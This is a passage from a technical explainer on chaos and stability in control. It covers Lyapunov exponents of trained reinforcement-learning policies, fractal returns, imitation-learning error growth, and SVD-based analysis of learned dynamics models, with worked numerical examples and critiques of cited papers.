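| Walker, run | 0.135 | 0.111 | 646 | 698 |
| Cheetah, run | 0.034 | 0.028 | 738 | 675 |

The penalty lowered the exponent on six of the seven tasks but made it negative on only one. The effect was large for the standing walker and modest for most of the others, and rewards were similar with and without the penalty.

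The penalty is only loosely related to a Lyapunov exponent. The three futures differ because the model and the policy both draw random numbers at every step, so the penalty measures accumulated noise, like the state variance in the section on transient growth. A policy can also reduce the penalty by acting less randomly.

Young and Pugeault then added random noise to the observations. The policies with the penalty did better than standard Dreamer on four of the six tasks, and about as well on the standing walker and the cheetah. But the exponent fell most on the standing walker, where noise tolerance barely changed, and rose only on the swing-up task, where noise tolerance improved. The penalty probably helps against noise, but these results give little reason to think that a lower exponent is the cause.

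### Newer agents

*GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) repeated the measurement by multiplying Jacobians, using policies newly trained with SAC and PPO, an algorithm that improves a policy from batches of fresh experience. It also added a simulated humanoid that had to stand, walk or run. The exponents were again positive in every case.

They trace the chaos to the reward. The humanoid's reward for walking depends only on the height, angle and speed of its torso, so a policy can score well while the arms and legs do something different each time. Their method therefore gives a trained policy a second round of training with a different reward:

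1. Run the policy from 128 starting states and keep the run with the highest total reward as a reference.
2. At each step, find the point of the reference closest to the robot's present observation.
3. Reward the robot for being close, at the next step, to the point that follows in the reference.

The new reward covers every dimension of the observation, so no part of the motion is free to drift.

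| Policy | Reward before | Reward after | Exponent before | Exponent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, walker walking | 976 | 974 | 0.066 | 0.005 |
| SAC, humanoid walking | 920 | 940 | 0.192 | 0.003 |
| PPO, walker walking | 961 | 904 | 0.046 | 0.053 |
| PPO, humanoid walking | 28 | 4 | 0.012 | 0.005 |

With SAC, the exponent fell by a factor of 8 to 56 across the six tasks, and the humanoid received slightly more reward because it fell over less often. This is good evidence that a robot can walk without chaos. With PPO, the largest reduction was about threefold, and the exponent rose on the walker's walking task, so the paper's figures don't support its claim of a roughly tenfold reduction for PPO too.

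The last row shows that a low exponent alone does not indicate a good controller. PPO never learned to make the humanoid walk, yet its exponent was far below that of the SAC policy that walked well, because a robot lying on the floor is quite predictable.

### Is a positive exponent a problem?

These results come from two people at one university, and the second paper is not an independent replication. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhang and Gao, 2025) also describes positive exponents as typical of continuous control, but as a premise of its argument. The basic finding seems solid, since finite perturbations and Jacobians both gave positive values.

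The exact values are less certain because the derivative jumps when a foot hits the ground, or changes very steeply if the simulator softens the impact. Suppose a foot comes down at one metre per second, and in a second copy of the simulation it starts 0.1 millimetres higher. The second foot lands 0.1 milliseconds later, and in between the two differ in speed by one metre per second. A smaller offset shortens this interval but doesn't reduce the difference in speed. An estimate from finite perturbations mixes many ordinary steps with a few such jumps, so it may depend on the size of the perturbation. Young and Pugeault checked in 2024 that their results settled as they added iterations and starting states, but they don't report checking the effect of perturbation size.

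Zero is also the lowest value that a walking robot can realistically reach. On flat ground, shifting the whole robot sideways by a centimetre changes nothing else, and a policy that doesn't observe its horizontal position never corrects the shift, so the exponent in that direction is exactly zero. The values of 0.003 to 0.005 after the second round of training may effectively be zero, since thirtyfold transient growth alone would add 0.0034 over 1,000 steps.

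An exponent also measures how fast errors grow, but not how large they get. Dreamer's pole-balancing policy had a positive exponent and still scored 979 out of 1,000, because the pole wandered unpredictably only within a small region near upright. This unpredictability would matter for two robots that must move in step, but hardly for one that only has to keep a pole up.

### Rough returns

Chaos can also make a policy harder to train. Reinforcement learning maximises the return, the sum of future rewards with the reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below one, often 0.99. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) examines how much the return can change when the policy's parameters change slightly.

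A change of size $\delta$ alters the state after $t$ steps by about $\delta e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the largest exponent. Its effect on the return is therefore about $\delta(\gamma e^{\lambda})^t$. If $\lambda<-\ln\gamma$, these terms shrink, and the total effect is proportional to $\delta$. If $\lambda>-\ln\gamma$, they grow until the error is as large as the bounded region allows, which takes about $\ln(1/\delta)/\lambda$ steps. By then the discount is

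$$\gamma^{\ln(1/\delta)/\lambda}=\delta^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{-\ln\gamma}{\lambda}<1.$$

Wang and colleagues prove that the return changes by at most a constant times $\delta^\alpha$, and show with an example that no better general bound exists. In the example, the state doubles at each step until it reaches a limit of one, and the penalty at each step is the size of the state. With $\gamma=0.9$, the total discounted penalty is 3.93 when the state starts at 0.001, 1.38 when it starts at 0.000001, and zero when it starts at exactly zero.

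That return has one sharp point. In a chaotic loop there can be sharp points everywhere. If the reward for the wheel is the cosine of its angle $\varphi$, the return is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\cos(2^t\varphi),$$

a function that Weierstrass made famous because it is continuous but has no derivative anywhere. Hardy proved in 1916 that this holds whenever $2\gamma\ge1$, which is the same threshold, $\ln2\ge-\ln\gamma$. If a policy parameter sets the first angle, the return is just as jagged in that parameter, and no gradient exists for training to follow.

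With $\gamma=0.99$ the threshold is 0.01, and all the standard Dreamer policies exceed it. For the walking policy, $\alpha$ is 0.06, so shrinking a change in the parameters by a factor of a million would reduce the bound on its effect by a factor of only 2.4.

This is a worst case, however. The theorem limits how rough the return can be. It doesn't prove that every chaotic loop has a fractal return, although Young and Pugeault describe it as doing so. Averaging over starting states or random actions can smooth the return. With a finite horizon and a differentiable plant the return is always smooth, but over 1,000 steps an exponent of 0.16 allows slopes of around $10^{70}$.

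Training often works anyway. In 2025, Wang and colleagues took the simplest policy gradient method and updated its value network, which estimates the return, more times in each round. This change alone let the method match or beat PPO on the standard benchmarks they tried. They argue that the value network needs the extra updates because the return changes so quickly with the policy. Roughness may therefore make training take more computation without making it impossible.

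### Exploding gradients

Some methods train a policy by differentiating through the plant, and for these the multi-step Jacobian appears directly in the gradient. If $g$ is the gradient of a reward with respect to the state at step $t$, its gradient with respect to the starting state is $T_t^{\mathsf T}g$. The SVD shows what happens to it:

$$T_t^{\mathsf T}g=\sum_i\sigma_i\,(u_i^{\mathsf T}g)\,v_i.$$

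The part of $g$ along $u_1$ comes out along $v_1$, multiplied by the largest singular value. So the gradient explodes along the direction in which a starting error grows most, and at the same rate. The parts of the gradient along directions with negative exponents vanish. Engelken and colleagues therefore recommend starting the training of recurrent networks with many exponents close to zero.

Training alone seems to move the Lyapunov exponents of deep classifiers towards zero. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, treated layers as time steps and started training with exponents that were mostly negative, near zero or mostly positive. In all three cases, training moved the distribution towards zero. SAC and PPO don't differentiate through the plant, so exploding gradients don't push the closed loop's exponents towards zero. This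 may be one reason why those exponents can stay well above zero.

### Copying an expert

Imitation learning trains the policy to match an expert's actions, without using the return. Errors can still grow exponentially when the policy runs, even if the plant is stable by itself and the expert keeps it stable. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove this in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* for learners that see only the expert's demonstrations and don't know the plant's dynamics.

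The cause is that demonstrations fix the policy's actions at the states the expert visits, but not its Jacobian in directions the expert never explores. Their proof uses two plants with two state coordinates and two actions, which add directly to the state. With one choice of their free parameter, the plants and their experts are

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1.4&0.6\\-0.6&0.2\end{pmatrix},\quad K_1=\begin{pmatrix}-1.4&-0.6\\0.6&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}-0.9&0.6\\0&0.2\end{pmatrix},\quad K_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&-0.6\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

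Both plants are stable without control, with spectral radii of 0.8 and 0.9. Each expert makes its own plant more stable, with a spectral radius of 0.2. But if either expert controls the other plant, errors in the first coordinate grow by a factor of 2.3 per step.

Now suppose that all demonstrations start with the first coordinate at zero. In both plants the expert responds to a second coordinate of $s$ with the action $(-0.6s, 0)$, and the next state is $(0, 0.2s)$. The recordings are identical, so no learner can tell which plant it has. A linear policy that matches them perfectly has the form

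$$\hat K=\begin{pmatrix}a&-0.6\\b&0\end{pmatrix},$$

where the data say nothing about $a$ and $b$. In the first plant, this policy multiplies an error in the first coordinate by $1.4+a$ per step, and in the second by $-0.9+a$. These two numbers always differ by 2.3, so they can't both lie between −1 and 1. The best compromise, $a=-0.25$, still lets errors grow by 15% per step in both plants. An error of 0.001 then reaches a size of one in about 50 steps.

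Applying no control would be safe, but it would not match the expert. The first plant is stable only because its two coordinates counteract each other, and copying the expert's response to the second coordinate removes that effect. The learner then needs the rest of the expert's feedback, which is absent from the demonstrations.

In this linear example a policy could match the demonstrations exactly and never make the initial error. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore add a second region of states where the expert follows an unknown curved function. With $n$ demonstrations, a learner can match this function only to within about $\epsilon_n=n^{-s/k}$, where $k$ is the number of inputs and $s$ describes the function's smoothness. The remaining error pushes the state in exactly the direction that the demonstrations leave out. For any learner that returns a smooth, deterministic policy, there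 is a plant and an expert in this family for which the error when the policy runs for $H$ steps is at least

$$C\min\{1.05^H\epsilon_n,\ \text{a fixed limit}\}.$$

Over 100 steps, $1.05^H$ is about 130. If $s/k=1/2$, a learner would need roughly 17,000 times as many demonstrations to offset this factor. Neither adding noise that doesn't depend on the state nor learning differently from the same data helps. If the plant may be unstable by itself, growth is provably $2^H$, up to a limit, for every kind of policy.

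In their simulations of the stable construction, ordinary imitation performed the task worse as training went on, even though its error on held-out demonstrations kept falling. Even random actions did better in the long run, because they did not disrupt the plant's own stability.

The result covers the worst case in a specially built family, and ordinary robot tasks may be easier. It also suggests that a learner that knows the plant can consider only policies that stabilise it. If the expert's states spread out in every direction, for example because of added noise, the data determine the Jacobian well enough, and Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error then grows at most in proportion to the horizon. The fragility analysis of Li and colleagues supports the same remedy.

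Another option is action chunking, in which the policy plans several actions at once and carries them out without checking the state in between. Suppose the learner in the example copies the expert's sequence of actions and ignores the first coordinate. If it checks the state at every step, errors in the first plant grow by 40% per step. With chunks of ten steps, errors shrink by 9% per chunk in the first plant and by 65% in the second, because the plant's own stability has time to reduce them. Chunks of nine steps are slightly too short for the first plant, where errors would grow by 4% per chunk. Chunking relies on the plant being stable, so it doesn't protect a robot that falls over when its controller stops responding.

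## How is SVD used when the dynamics model is learned?

The calculations so far require the plant's derivatives, $A$ and $B$. Without reliable equations for the plant, engineers often train a network to predict the next state from the present state and action, and then differentiate the network. The singular values of the network's Jacobian affect how fast its prediction errors grow and which directions of the real plant a controller designed on the model can correct. A model that damps every direction gives well-behaved long predictions, but it misses any directions in which the plant does not damp errors, and those matter most for designing the controller.

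### How one-step errors add up

To predict many steps ahead, a model takes each of its own predictions as the next input, a procedure called a rollout. Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics*, split the error of a rollout into two parts. Let $\varepsilon(t)$ be the error that the model makes in one step from the true state, and let $\hat A(t)$ be its Jacobian with respect to the state. The total error then follows

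$$e(t+1)\approx \hat A(t)\,e(t)+\varepsilon(t),$$

so each one-step error passes through the product of all the later Jacobians:

$$e(n)\approx\varepsilon(n-1)+\hat A(n-1)\,\varepsilon(n-2)+\hat A(n-1)\hat A(n-2)\,\varepsilon(n-3)+\dots$$

Ordinary training minimises only $\varepsilon$ and does not limit the products. If every step adds the same error and multiplies the existing error by $a$, the total error after $n$ steps is $(a^n-1)/(a-1)$ times the one-step error.

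| Multiplier per step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.0002 | 10 | 101 | 1,107 |
| 1.05 | 12.6 | 2,610 | about $3\times10^{22}$ |

With a multiplier of 1.05, making the one-step error ten times smaller buys only about 47 more steps.

The multipliers 1.0002 and 1.05 are close to those Ainslie and colleagues measured. They trained 29 networks on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaos in one space dimension, mostly with a time step of 0.001. Two networks predicted the next state directly. Their Jacobians had largest eigenvalues of about 1.05 and 1.06, and their errors reached the maximum possible size within tens to hundreds of steps. The other 27 predicted a rate of change, which a numerical integration formula added to the present state. Their Jacobians have the form $I+\Delta t\,(\dots)$, so the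 eigenvalues were very close to one and the error grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

The small time step explains much of this contrast. The state hardly changes in 0.001 time units, so a direct network has to learn the identity map almost perfectly, whereas the other design has it built in. An eigenvalue near one is therefore not evidence that a network has learned the right dynamics, as Ainslie and colleagues point out. They compared two of the networks with the linear part of the equation, which implies a largest eigenvalue of 1.00025. The networks' largest eigenvalues were 1.000175 and 1.000201, so their differences from one were at least of the right order of magnitude.

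The largest eigenvalue clearly separates the two designs but is little help in distinguishing among the 27 networks. Ainslie and colleagues' formula predicts the error after ten steps well, but a multiplier of 1.0002 changes that prediction by less than 0.1%, so the test mostly confirms that one-step errors add up. Two of the networks had the same largest eigenvalue to four decimal places but visibly different errors, mainly because one made smaller one-step errors.

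A single multiplier also works only when the Jacobian is nearly normal, as it is here because it equals the identity plus a small correction. If a model had the running example's $J$ as its Jacobian, a constant one-step error of 0.01 in the second coordinate would act like the constant push in the section on model error. The total error would approach 1.0, ten times the estimate based on the spectral radius.

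Ainslie and colleagues also trained networks with a loss that penalises $\hat A e$, the error that the Jacobian passes on. For the simplest integration formula, the error over the first 100 steps grew as $t^{0.916}$, compared with $t^{0.956}$ under the ordinary loss. This is a modest gain of about 17% less growth over 100 steps.

### Fixing the singular values by construction

Another approach is to build the model so that its singular values can't leave a chosen range. In 2018, Zhang, Lei and Dhillon published a way to do this for recurrent networks, where they wanted to stop gradients from exploding or vanishing. They store each weight matrix as the factors of its SVD, $W=USV^{\mathsf T}$:

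1. Store $U$ and $V$ as lists of vectors. Each vector $h$ defines a reflection, $I-2hh^{\mathsf T}/\|h\|^2$, and a product of reflections is orthogonal whatever the vectors are.
2. Store one unrestricted number for each singular value, and pass it through an S-shaped function that maps it into the permitted range.
3. To multiply by $W$, apply the reflections of $V^{\mathsf T}$, scale by the singular values, and apply the reflections of $U$.
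4. Train the vectors and the unrestricted numbers by ordinary gradient descent.

Spectral normalization limits only the largest singular value, whereas this method can also keep the smallest one away from zero. Drgoňa, Tuor and colleagues later used such factorised weights in models of controlled plants. In their block-structured models, one network describes how the state evolves by itself, another describes the effect of the action, and the model adds their outputs. The limit on singular values can then apply to the state network alone, so that old errors shrink over time while actions still affect the state. In their work on dissipative networks, they analyse when such a model loses energy, so that its predictions stay bounded.

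How much this limit reduces accuracy depends on the plant and the units. Suppose the true dynamics are the running example's $J$, and the model is a single matrix with singular values of at most one. If the data cover all directions equally, the best fit keeps the singular vectors of $J$ and lowers the largest singular value from 2.31 to 1. The fitted matrix has a spectral radius of 0.56, compared with 0.9 for $J$, so the effect of the starting state decays much too fast in the model. But if the engineer measures the second coordinate in units 20 times finer, the largest singular value of $J$ is 0.92, so the limit doesn't reduce accuracy.

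If the plant is unstable, changing the units can't make its true model satisfy the constraint, because the spectral norm is never below the spectral radius, which is 1.3 for the example's plant without control. In the original units, the best fit under the constraint has a spectral radius of 0.68, so an engineer who trusted this model would conclude that the plant settles by itself and needs no controller. The constraint is reasonable for the temperature of a building, which loses heat on its own, but not for a drone.

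A built-in limit may also fail to cover the whole model. Du, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Constitutive Markov Physics-Informed Neural Operator (MPNO) for Autoregressive Stability*, predict the stress in concrete as a projectile hits it. The core of their network is a symmetric matrix that spreads information between neighbouring points. They divide this matrix by an estimate of its largest eigenvalue, so that its spectral norm and spectral radius are both one. The limit doesn't apply to the model's encoder, its decoder, or the small networks between the spreading steps. They therefore computed the Jacobian of the complete model at one state, with and without normalising the core.

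| Model | Spectral norm | Spectral radius | Last step with growth above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| With normalised core | 1.58 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Without | 1.32 | 0.90 | 6 |

The model with the larger spectral norm had much shorter transient growth, so ranking the two by the norms of single Jacobians would have put them in the wrong order.

The spectral radius of 0.83 is not typical, though. Over six test runs, the average was about 1.05 with normalisation and 1.13 without. All six forecasts still stayed bounded for 29 steps, but their relative error rose from 0.85 to 0.98. Forecasting zero everywhere would give an error of 1.00, so by the end the forecasts had almost no predictive value.

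### Training the Jacobians to be normal

Pervez and Locatello (2026), in *Controlling Transient Amplification Improves Long-horizon Rollouts*, leave the singular values free and penalise non-normality. Their loss adds two terms to the one-step prediction error:

$$\mathbb E\,\big\|(\hat A_t^{\mathsf T}\hat A_t-\hat A_t\hat A_t^{\mathsf T})v\big\|^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb E\,\big\|(\hat A_{t+1}\hat A_t-\hat A_t\hat A_{t+1})v\big\|^2,$$

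where $v$ is a random Gaussian vector. The expression on the left is zero when the Jacobian is normal, and the one on the right is zero when the Jacobians of successive steps commute, meaning that their order doesn't matter. Averaging over $v$ gives the sum of squared entries of the matrix in brackets, so training needs only a few Jacobian-vector and vector-Jacobian products. The Jacobians are those of the map from one internal representation of the network to the next. The penalties add roughly 10–30% to the training time and nothing to the time for a prediction.

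The clearest test uses the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water and isn't chaotic, so a long forecast can in principle stay accurate. Pervez and Locatello trained on single waves for 200 steps, then tested on up to three colliding waves for 5,000 steps. They also tested PDE-Refiner, an earlier method that corrects each prediction repeatedly and takes five times as much computation. The table gives the squared error relative to the size of the signal.

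| Step | Plain network | PDE-Refiner | Network with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0002 | 0.0038 | 0.016 |
| 200 | 0.021 | 0.011 | 0.021 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.066 | 0.025 |
| 5,000 | 1.8 | 0.38 | 0.061 |

The penalties make the forecast 80 times worse after 50 steps but 30 times better after 5,000. Ranking models by their one-step error can give the wrong order, which is even clearer with another type of network, the Fourier neural operator. Without the penalties, its one-step error was more than four times lower, but its error after 200 steps was 0.31, compared with 0.0015 with them.

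Pervez and Locatello found similar gains elsewhere:

- **Vorticity.** For a chaotic model of two-dimensional flow, the root-mean-square error after 200 steps was nine times smaller with the penalties. The plain network became unstable within the length of the training data.
- **Weather.** They gave FourCastNet, a pretrained weather model, further training on three years of data that it had already seen. Without the penalties, the ten-day error in surface temperature tripled. With them, it was 41% lower than for the original model. On the upper-air variables the model with penalties stayed within about 3% of the original.
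- **Sea-surface temperature.** Over a forecast of 376 weeks, the average error was three times smaller. This forecast had only one starting date.

These are good results, but the theory behind them is weak. Suppose every Jacobian has a spectral norm of at most $\alpha<1$ and a spectral radius of at most $\rho$, and suppose that all of them are nearly normal and nearly commute. Pervez and Locatello's theorem then bounds the gain over $T$ steps by

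$$\rho^T+2T\alpha^{T-1}\delta,$$

where $\delta$ goes to zero as the Jacobians approach exact normality and commutativity.

The assumption that $\alpha<1$ rules out the growth that the theorem is meant to explain, because it limits the gain over $T$ steps to at most $\alpha^T$. Pervez and Locatello state this inequality, but they also claim that contracting steps can combine to give a product far larger than $\alpha^T$, which is impossible. At best, the theorem explains why errors decay faster, and it is useful for that only over short horizons, since the term with $\delta$ exceeds $\alpha^T$ once $T$ is larger than $\alpha/(2\delta)$. With $\alpha=0.95$ and $\delta=0.01$, the bound $\alpha^T$ is tighter from step 48 on.

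The bound also does not require the Jacobians to commute. A normal Jacobian's spectral norm equals its spectral radius, so the same inequality gives $\rho^T$ whatever order the Jacobians are multiplied in. Jacobians that commute but are not normal can still amplify errors. For example, the powers of the running example's $J$ all commute, yet they amplify errors by a factor of up to 5.42.

A model that satisfied the assumption would also be useless for forecasting. With $\alpha=0.95$, two forecasts from different starting states would differ after 100 steps by at most 0.6% of their initial difference, so the forecast would barely depend on the starting state. A faithful model of the chaotic flow has to amplify small differences.

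The penalties may help simply because they make the network less sensitive. Both grow with the fourth power of the Jacobian's size, so halving the Jacobian cuts them to a sixteenth without making the Jacobian any more normal. A comparison with a network trained to have a small Jacobian would help settle this, but the main experiments don't include one.

Normality also depends on the coordinates. The running example is diagonal, and therefore normal, in coordinates along its eigenvectors, but the physical error still grows by the same amount. Training determines the network's internal coordinates, so a low penalty in those coordinates doesn't guarantee little growth in the physical state. The theory applies even less directly to FourCastNet, because the penalties compare two blocks of the network within one time step rather than successive steps.

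### Predicting well without the unstable direction

Besides forecasting, a model used for control must represent whatever the controller has to correct. Many robots observe the world through cameras, and an image contains far too many numbers for ordinary control design. An encoder network compresses each observation into a short latent state $z$, and the model predicts the next latent state. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) trains the encoder and the predictor together, without reconstructing the image. The encoder could make prediction trivial by mapping every image to the same latent state, so the training loss also needs a term that keeps the latent states spread out. One such term, SIGReg, pushes their distribution towards a standard Gaussian.

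Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, prove that this training can reach its minimum while the encoder discards every unstable direction. The running example shows how. Without control, its plant is

$$x_1(t+1)=0.9\,x_1(t)+2\,x_2(t),\qquad x_2(t+1)=1.3\,x_2(t)+u(t),$$

and errors along $(5,1)$ grow by 30% per step. Let the latent state be the single number $z=x_1-5x_2$. Then

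$$z(t+1)=0.9\,z(t)-5\,u(t).$$

This is exact, so latent predictions are perfect over any horizon, and rescaling $z$ gives it whatever spread the loss requires. But $z$ is zero at $(5,1)$ and all its multiples. As the state diverges in that direction, a controller that sees only $z$ receives the same input as it would at the goal.

The latent state $z=x_2$ is just as predictable, since $z(t+1)=1.3\,z(t)+u(t)$, and the policy $-0.5z$ is the one used from the start of the example. Comparing prediction errors therefore doesn't show that this encoder is better than the useless one.

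Toso and colleagues also prove the general condition for linear plants. A controller that receives only the latent state can stabilise the plant if and only if every mode that doesn't decay by itself affects the latent state, a property called detectability.

They encourage this by adding a network that infers the actions taken during a short window from the latent states at its start and end. They prove that if the network does this perfectly, the encoder preserves every direction that actions can reach within the window.

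Perfect reconstruction requires the latent state to have at least as many coordinates as there are action values in the window. In the running example, the latent state is one number, so the window can contain only one action. The useless encoder then meets this condition, since $u(t)=(0.9\,z(t)-z(t+1))/5$. The theorem doesn't exclude this encoder, because a single action can't reach $(5,1)$. With longer windows, the network can recover exactly one combination of the actions from either encoder, so both encoders have the same loss if the actions are independent and equally variable. The support for the method comes mainly from its experiments.

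Toso and colleagues tried three ways of choosing actions with each model on a simulated pole on a cart, in ten trials each. One, the linear quadratic regulator, uses only the model's Jacobians at the upright position. The other two are planners that search for good actions by running the full nonlinear model, one by random sampling and the other by following gradients.

| Training, with one-step prediction | Regulator | Sampling planner | Gradient planner |
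|---|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Action reconstruction | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Action reconstruction clearly improves the Jacobians, but the planners' success suggests that the encoder trained without it had not discarded the unstable mode. If it had, the planners would have had nothing to react to as the pole tipped over. The latent state probably contained the information, and the model's linearisation misrepresented it. A model can therefore be good enough for planning and still have a Jacobian whose singular values or eigenvalues are misleading.

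On a two-legged walker, even a planner did poorly without the better model, which used action reconstruction. With that model, the planner moved the robot 9.15 metres on average, compared with 0.06 and 0.66 metres with two models that used SIGReg. With the true simulator as its model, it reached 14.43 metres.

### Finding the unstable directions in data

If only a few directions are unstable, a learner can look for those and ignore the rest. Toso, Ye and Anderson do this for linear plants with unknown matrices in *Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* (2025). They restrict the policy to the form $K=\theta\,\Phi^{\mathsf T}$, where the columns of $\Phi$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the unstable subspace, and train only the small matrix $\theta$. The amount of data needed then grows with the square of the number of unstable modes rather than the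 square of the number of state coordinates. For a plant with 40 coordinates and one unstable mode, this reduces the data needed by a factor of 1,600, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Training starts from a policy that applies no control, so the method first multiplies $A$ and $B$ by a factor small enough to make the uncontrolled plant stable. It then raises the factor in stages towards one, improving the policy at each stage, until the policy stabilises the real plant.

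$\Phi$ must come from the unstable eigenvectors of $A^{\mathsf T}$ (the left eigenvectors of $A$), not those of $A$ itself. In the running example, the left eigenvector is $(0,1)$, while the ordinary eigenvector is $(5,1)$, or $(0.98, 0.20)$ after scaling to length one. With $(0,1)$, the policy responds only to the second coordinate, and the first decays by itself.

With $(0.98,0.20)$, the reduced problem also looks easy. It has one state, which evolves as $1.3z+0.196u$, and the gain $\theta=-5$ appears to shrink errors to a third of their size at each step. On the real plant, the same gain makes errors grow by a factor of about 3.2 per step. No value of $\theta$ stabilises the real plant here, because the part of the state that the policy does not use feeds back into the part that it controls.

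An SVD can find the left unstable directions from recorded trajectories of the adjoint system, which has $A^{\mathsf T}$ in place of $A$. Toso, Ye and Anderson take their data from this system. Its unstable components grow while the others shrink, so the unstable ones come to dominate the recording. In the running example, suppose the adjoint system starts at $(1,0)$, and the starting state and the next ten states form the columns of a matrix. The leading output direction of that matrix is within 0.7 degrees of $(0,1)$. A differentiable simulator can supply such data through vector-Jacobian products, but a physical robot can't run the adjoint system.

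Engineers more often apply an SVD to ordinary trajectory data and keep the directions with the largest singular values, a method called proper orthogonal decomposition. Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu (2026) warn in *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses* that this can drop an unstable mode that is barely excited in the data. Suppose one mode starts at 0.01 and grows by 1% per step, while another starts at 1 and shrinks by 1% per step. After 40 steps the growing mode is only about 0.015, and it takes about 230 steps to overtake the other. The singular values measure how much of each direction the data contains, not whether that direction will grow.

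### When stabilising the model stabilises the plant

Detectability ensures that some controller can stabilise the plant from the latent state, but not that a controller designed on the latent model will do so. For that, Lutkus and colleagues add the condition that if an error lies only in directions the encoder ignores, the plant must keep it in those directions at the next step. Three latent states for the running example show what each condition contributes.

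| Latent state | Ignored direction | What the plant does to it | Control from the latent state |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ | $(1,0)$ | shrinks it by 10%, and it stays invisible | $-0.5z$ stabilises the plant |
| $x_1-5x_2$ | $(5,1)$ | enlarges it by 30%, and it stays invisible | impossible |
| $0.98x_1+0.20x_2$ | $(1,-5)$ | turns part of it into a visible error | no fixed gain works, though the reduced model suggests many |

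Lutkus and colleagues show that a suitable loss can make both conditions hold approximately. The model has to encode the starting state, predict several steps ahead in the latent space, and reconstruct the full state at every step with a decoder. Over a long enough horizon, an unstable mode accounts for so much of the state that no model can reconstruct it without that mode.

In the running example, the SVD of $A$ gives $(0.31,0.95)$ as the input direction amplified most in one step, which is 18 degrees from the left unstable direction $(0,1)$. Over a ten-step horizon, the most amplified input direction is only 0.3 degrees from $(0,1)$.

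The paper's main theorem covers linear plants whose full state is available. It assumes that the latent state is large enough to represent every mode that doesn't decay, that the horizon is long enough, and that training finds the best possible parameters. Under these assumptions, a controller that minimises the H-infinity norm of the latent loop also stabilises the real plant.

Both the decoder and the long horizon are necessary. A loss that compares only latent states always has minimisers that hide an unstable mode, however long the horizon. Reconstruction over a single step can fail too, because for some plants no gain that stabilises the learned model also stabilises the real plant.

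Lutkus and colleagues also tested the idea on a simulated flexible arm with 20 sections, 40 state coordinates, and one unstable mode at the upright position. They trained two nonlinear models on 2,000 two-second trajectories and designed a regulator from each model's linearisation. The model trained with reconstruction had an unstable eigenvalue almost equal to the true one, and its regulator returned the arm to upright from a strongly bent position. The model trained only on latent predictions had no unstable eigenvalue, and with its regulator the arm hit the ground within 0.46 seconds.

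If a plant is known to be unstable, an engineer can therefore check a learned model of it by computing the eigenvalues of the model's latent Jacobian, and should reject the model if they all lie inside the unit circle. Choosing the horizon is harder, because the length that the theorem requires depends on $A$ and $B$, which the engineer doesn't know, and a longer horizon brings back exploding gradients.

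## What do the singular vectors and the spread of the spectrum add?

The spectral norm gives only the size of the worst growth. The first right singular vector, $v_1$, is the direction of the small disturbance that grows most, and the first left singular vector, $u_1$, is the direction of the resulting response. The other singular values show whether the matrix strongly amplifies disturbances in one direction or several.

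Over six steps, the running example's loop applies the matrix

$$J^6=\begin{pmatrix}0.53&5.39\\0&0.26\end{pmatrix},\qquad \sigma_1=5.42,\quad v_1=(0.10,\,0.995),\quad u_1=(0.999,\,0.05).$$

The worst disturbance is almost entirely in the second coordinate, but the response to it is almost entirely in the first. An engineer who watched only the second coordinate would see the error shrink from about 1 to 0.26 and miss the first coordinate moving 5.4 units off target. A unit error along $v_2=(0.995,-0.10)$ shrinks to 0.03.

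### Sensors, actuators and test pushes

To rank sensors, we use the matrix $J^tBK$, because a measurement error affects the state only through the policy. A one-off measurement error $\eta$ changes the action by $K\eta$ and the next state by $BK\eta$, and after $t$ more steps the state error is $J^tBK\eta$. The policy $K=(0,-0.5)$ gives the first sensor zero weight, so an error there has no effect. A unit error in the second sensor becomes a state error of 2.70 seven steps later. A constant offset is worse because its effects accumulate. An offset of 0.01 in the second sensor moves the loop's resting state to $(-0.5,-0.025)$.

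With the better policy $K=(-0.1,-0.9)$, an error in the second sensor has nine times the effect of an equal error in the first. The first sensor is therefore the better one to improve only if its typical error is more than nine times that of the second. So it makes sense to multiply each column of $J^tBK$ by its sensor's typical error before computing the SVD.

The left singular vectors with the smallest singular values give the directions in which actuation is weak. In one step, the action in the example can't move the first coordinate. In two steps, the actions move the state by the matrix with columns $AB=(2,1.3)$ and $B=(0,1)$, whose singular values are 2.45 and 0.81. The weak output direction is $(0.61,-0.79)$, which raises the first coordinate while lowering the second. Moving the state in this direction takes three times as much action as moving it the same distance in the easiest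 direction. If a controller often needs to correct errors in a weak direction, the system may need another motor rather than more training.

The singular vectors also help a tester choose which pushes to try in a simulator. A random push is a poor test in a large system because it usually has only a small component along $v_1$, typically about 0.14 for a unit push with 48 state coordinates. Power iteration finds $v_1$ for a whole stretch of a trajectory, as it does for a single step. The tester can then push along $v_1$ and $-v_1$ with increasing force and compare the results with the prediction. The linear calculation predicts responses of equal size for the two signs, but the real loop may respond differently to each. If the two largest singular values are nearly equal, $v_1$ is close to arbitrary within a plane, and the tester should try several directions in that plane.

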